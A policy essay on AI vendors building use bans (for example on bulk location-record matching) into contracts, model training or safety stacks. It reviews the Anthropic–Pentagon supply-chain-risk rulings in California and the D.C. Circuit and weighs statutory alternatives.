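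The ban has to mention purchased data. Otherwise the Pentagon could argue that analyzing purchased records is not surveillance, an argument Brad Carson imagined against OpenAI's amendment.

A vendor that bans a broad category of use accepts that it will sometimes block work that is lawful and worth doing. The Pentagon might want to know what a foreign spy could learn about its soldiers from data brokers, such as which phones spend the night at a missile base and then travel to family homes. To find out, an analyst would have to match many Americans' phones to names. An exception for employees who have agreed to the test would solve this, but only if someone thought of it beforehand. An agency might also want to find people who had not evacuated after an emergency.

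### In the contract or in the model

A vendor can put a ban in its contract, or build it into the product through training or the safety stack. The customer can easily read and negotiate a contractual ban before signing, and can plan to use another supplier for the forbidden work. But the vendor can't object to a violation until it learns of it, so any remedy comes after the use.

A trained ban applies to every request, even after the vendor has handed over the model and can no longer see it. Anthropic already uses training this way for some subjects. According to the D.C. Circuit, the company has prevented Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

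Anthropic also trains Claude on broader principles, which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". These principles can cover cases that nobody listed, but they make refusals harder to predict. An officer who knew what to expect from a rule about linking a hundred people's records to names could not easily tell how a model would weigh individual privacy against the need to find a courier.

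The Pentagon worried most about restrictions it could not see. Government lawyers told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic could "surreptitiously" change a future model to reflect its own moral and policy views, whatever the contract said. Judge Rita Lin found no articulable basis for believing that the company would do this. Still, the general concern is reasonable, because a customer cannot inspect a model's training the way it can read a contract. A vendor could disclose every ban it has trained into the model and supply sample requests that the model should refuse, which the Pentagon could add to its own tests.

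A ban in the safety stack is easier to change than one trained into the model, since the vendor can update a classifier without training a new model. The vendor can also use the classifier to count attempts. But the vendor has to run the system, and under terms like those reported for Google, the government can have the filters adjusted.

Putting the same ban in both the contract and the model's training seems best. A refusal looks like a defect or defiance if the contract doesn't include the ban. Unless the model is also trained to refuse, enforcing the ban depends on the vendor finding out what happened.

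### What the two courts decided

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It won in California and lost in Washington. The definitions in the two laws look similar, but the differences mattered a great deal:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
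| What might they do? | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Which court ruled? | The federal district court in California, on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit, on September 25 |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld, 2 to 1 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not a company's open position on contract terms. Emil Michael had written that Anthropic was seeking an operational veto by restricting operations "beyond the limitations imposed by law", and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Judge Lin disagreed, reasoning that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on particular terms.

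She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin thought this behavior did not fit with a genuine fear of sabotage.

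The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the part of his February 27 announcement that barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Justice Department argued that the section 3252 designation was fairly narrow. A contractor could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, on the law firm Wiley's website.

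Lin's ruling protects a vendor from punishment but does not entitle it to a contract. She said twice that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier. A vendor that insists on a ban can therefore lose the contract it was negotiating. Anthropic had feared losing far more: between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients with military work, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

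The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows only the D.C. Circuit to review such an exclusion. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that days after Lin's final ruling, the government told the court that the ruling had no bearing on the separate designation.

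In the September opinion, written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that keep it from performing certain tasks, and that these had blocked government users' requests more than once. The majority concluded that the company could therefore "manipulate" the product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

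Anthropic had argued that it cannot intervene in a deployed model. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. It also concluded that the Pentagon did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude to find a milder solution. The judges rejected the constitutional claims as well. On free speech, they concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, whereas Lin had found that the company's public criticism was a substantial motive.

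Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as referring to subversive and deceptive acts, based on neighboring words in the statute such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a threat.

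The majority has some support in the text. In the 2018 law, Congress wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. But Henderson's reading seems better overall, because the majority's has no obvious limit. Every leading vendor trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety stack. If building in a refusal is manipulation, the Pentagon could designate any of these vendors. Frazier (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, published in Lawfare, that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's statements suggest that it had different threats in mind.

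The ruling could also affect a vendor that accepts a lawful-use clause and bans no categories of use. Suppose its model refuses the phone-location request because it predicts that a court would find the matching illegal. The model has still denied the Pentagon a function, and the vendor's training caused the refusal. The Pentagon would have to show that excluding the vendor was necessary to protect national security, but on the majority's reading, the vendor's respect for the law would not exempt it from the definition.

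The two decisions can both stand because they interpret different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252. For now, a vendor that insists on banning certain uses has some protection from a boycott or a government-wide ban, but the Pentagon can exclude it as both a contractor and a subcontractor. Section 4713 gives similar powers to the heads of other agencies.

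The Computer & Communications Industry Association said in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increased uncertainty for contractors. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that companies may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. But silence might not help much, because on the majority's account Anthropic's refusal of the contract term led to its exclusion, and the company could have refused just as firmly in private.

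On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, filed in support, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision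 (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### Writing the ban into a statute

If Congress banned these uses, a vendor would not have to risk its business by insisting on prohibiting them. A statute would also bind the government whichever model it used, including an open-weight model it ran itself. And it would remove the complaint that a private company was making military policy.

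Congress has considered rules of this kind. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, for killing without human authorization and for launching nuclear weapons. It had not become law by the time of Warren's July letter to Hegseth. An older bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

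Congress usually makes such rules through the defense authorization bill, because it passes one nearly every year. The act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still deciding what to include in the next defense bill.

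Unlike a contractual ban, a statutory ban is open to secret interpretation by OLC, as FISA's limits on wiretapping were when John Yoo interpreted them. A vendor with only a lawful-use clause would then have the original problem of not knowing which uses the government considers lawful.

Congress could make this harder by describing the forbidden use in plain factual terms and refusing to fund it. It could also require the government to publish any legal opinion that narrows the ban, and let affected people sue. The vendor could repeat the statute's words in its contract as a separate promise by the government, to be read in their ordinary sense. OLC could still reinterpret the statute, but that would not automatically change the promise.

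### Who should set the limit

Hegseth and Michael say that an elected government should decide how the military fights, within the law. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, argues similarly in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vendor supplying something the military depends on while keeping control over its lawful uses, which leaves commanders uncertain about what will work.

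The uncertainty is a strong objection to a vague ban, or to one that a company can reinterpret during an operation, but a much weaker one to a clear ban that the Pentagon reads before signing. The military then knows which work needs another supplier. Agencies had already used Claude with both bans in place, and Anthropic says that, apart from the dispute over its terms, it received only positive feedback about the model's performance. This is good evidence that the bans were workable, although it doesn't show what the Pentagon wanted to do next.

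The democratic objection depends partly on how many suppliers there are. The Pentagon had eight other companies to turn to, so Anthropic's bans limited only what Anthropic would sell. If every capable vendor imposed the same ban, or if one company that imposed it were far ahead of the rest, a few executives would in effect be making national policy. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" at the meeting where he threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it.

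After the designation, Anthropic said it would provide its models to the military at nominal cost so that troops would not lose important tools during major combat operations. "Veto" is therefore a misleading word for what the company did, at least if it means the power to stop an operation already under way.

Amodei answers the democratic objection by saying that AI can sometimes undermine democratic values and that the law has not caught up. In a January essay he called for "bright red lines" against abuses by democracies themselves. His argument is a good reason for caution, but it does not establish that a company should make the final decision. A temporary ban would be one way to respect both sides. A contract could forbid the bulk matching of phones to names until Congress passes a law that expressly deals with it, and then follow that law.

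Some people doubt that bans help at all. They might say that anyone who distrusts the government's reading of a statute should also distrust its reading of a ban. A Pentagon lawyer who can find that a statute permits bulk collection can also find that 9,000 people aren't a "mass". And if the vendor can't see how its system is used, it will never learn that the government read the ban that way.

This is right about vague bans. The vendor may be at a disadvantage, because courts sometimes resolve an ambiguity against the party that supplied the wording. But explicit terms leave less room for interpretation. "No mass surveillance of Americans" is vaguer than "no linking of location records for more than a hundred people in the United States to names or home addresses, whether the records were bought, compelled or found in public". To argue that the second version allows linking records for 9,000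 people, a lawyer would have to deny that the records concern locations or that they cover more than a hundred people. A customer could still try to evade the ban by splitting the job into batches of ninety, so the ban should count all related requests together.

The government's interpretation also has less authority over a ban than over a statute. An OLC opinion settles what a law means for the executive branch, but the vendor is a party to the contract and can read the whole ban. Because the ban involves no classified rule, the two sides could attach fifty sample requests to the contract, each marked as allowed or forbidden. The vendor could train the model on some of them and the Pentagon could test it on the rest. Most disagreements about the wording would then come up before anyone used the model in an operation.
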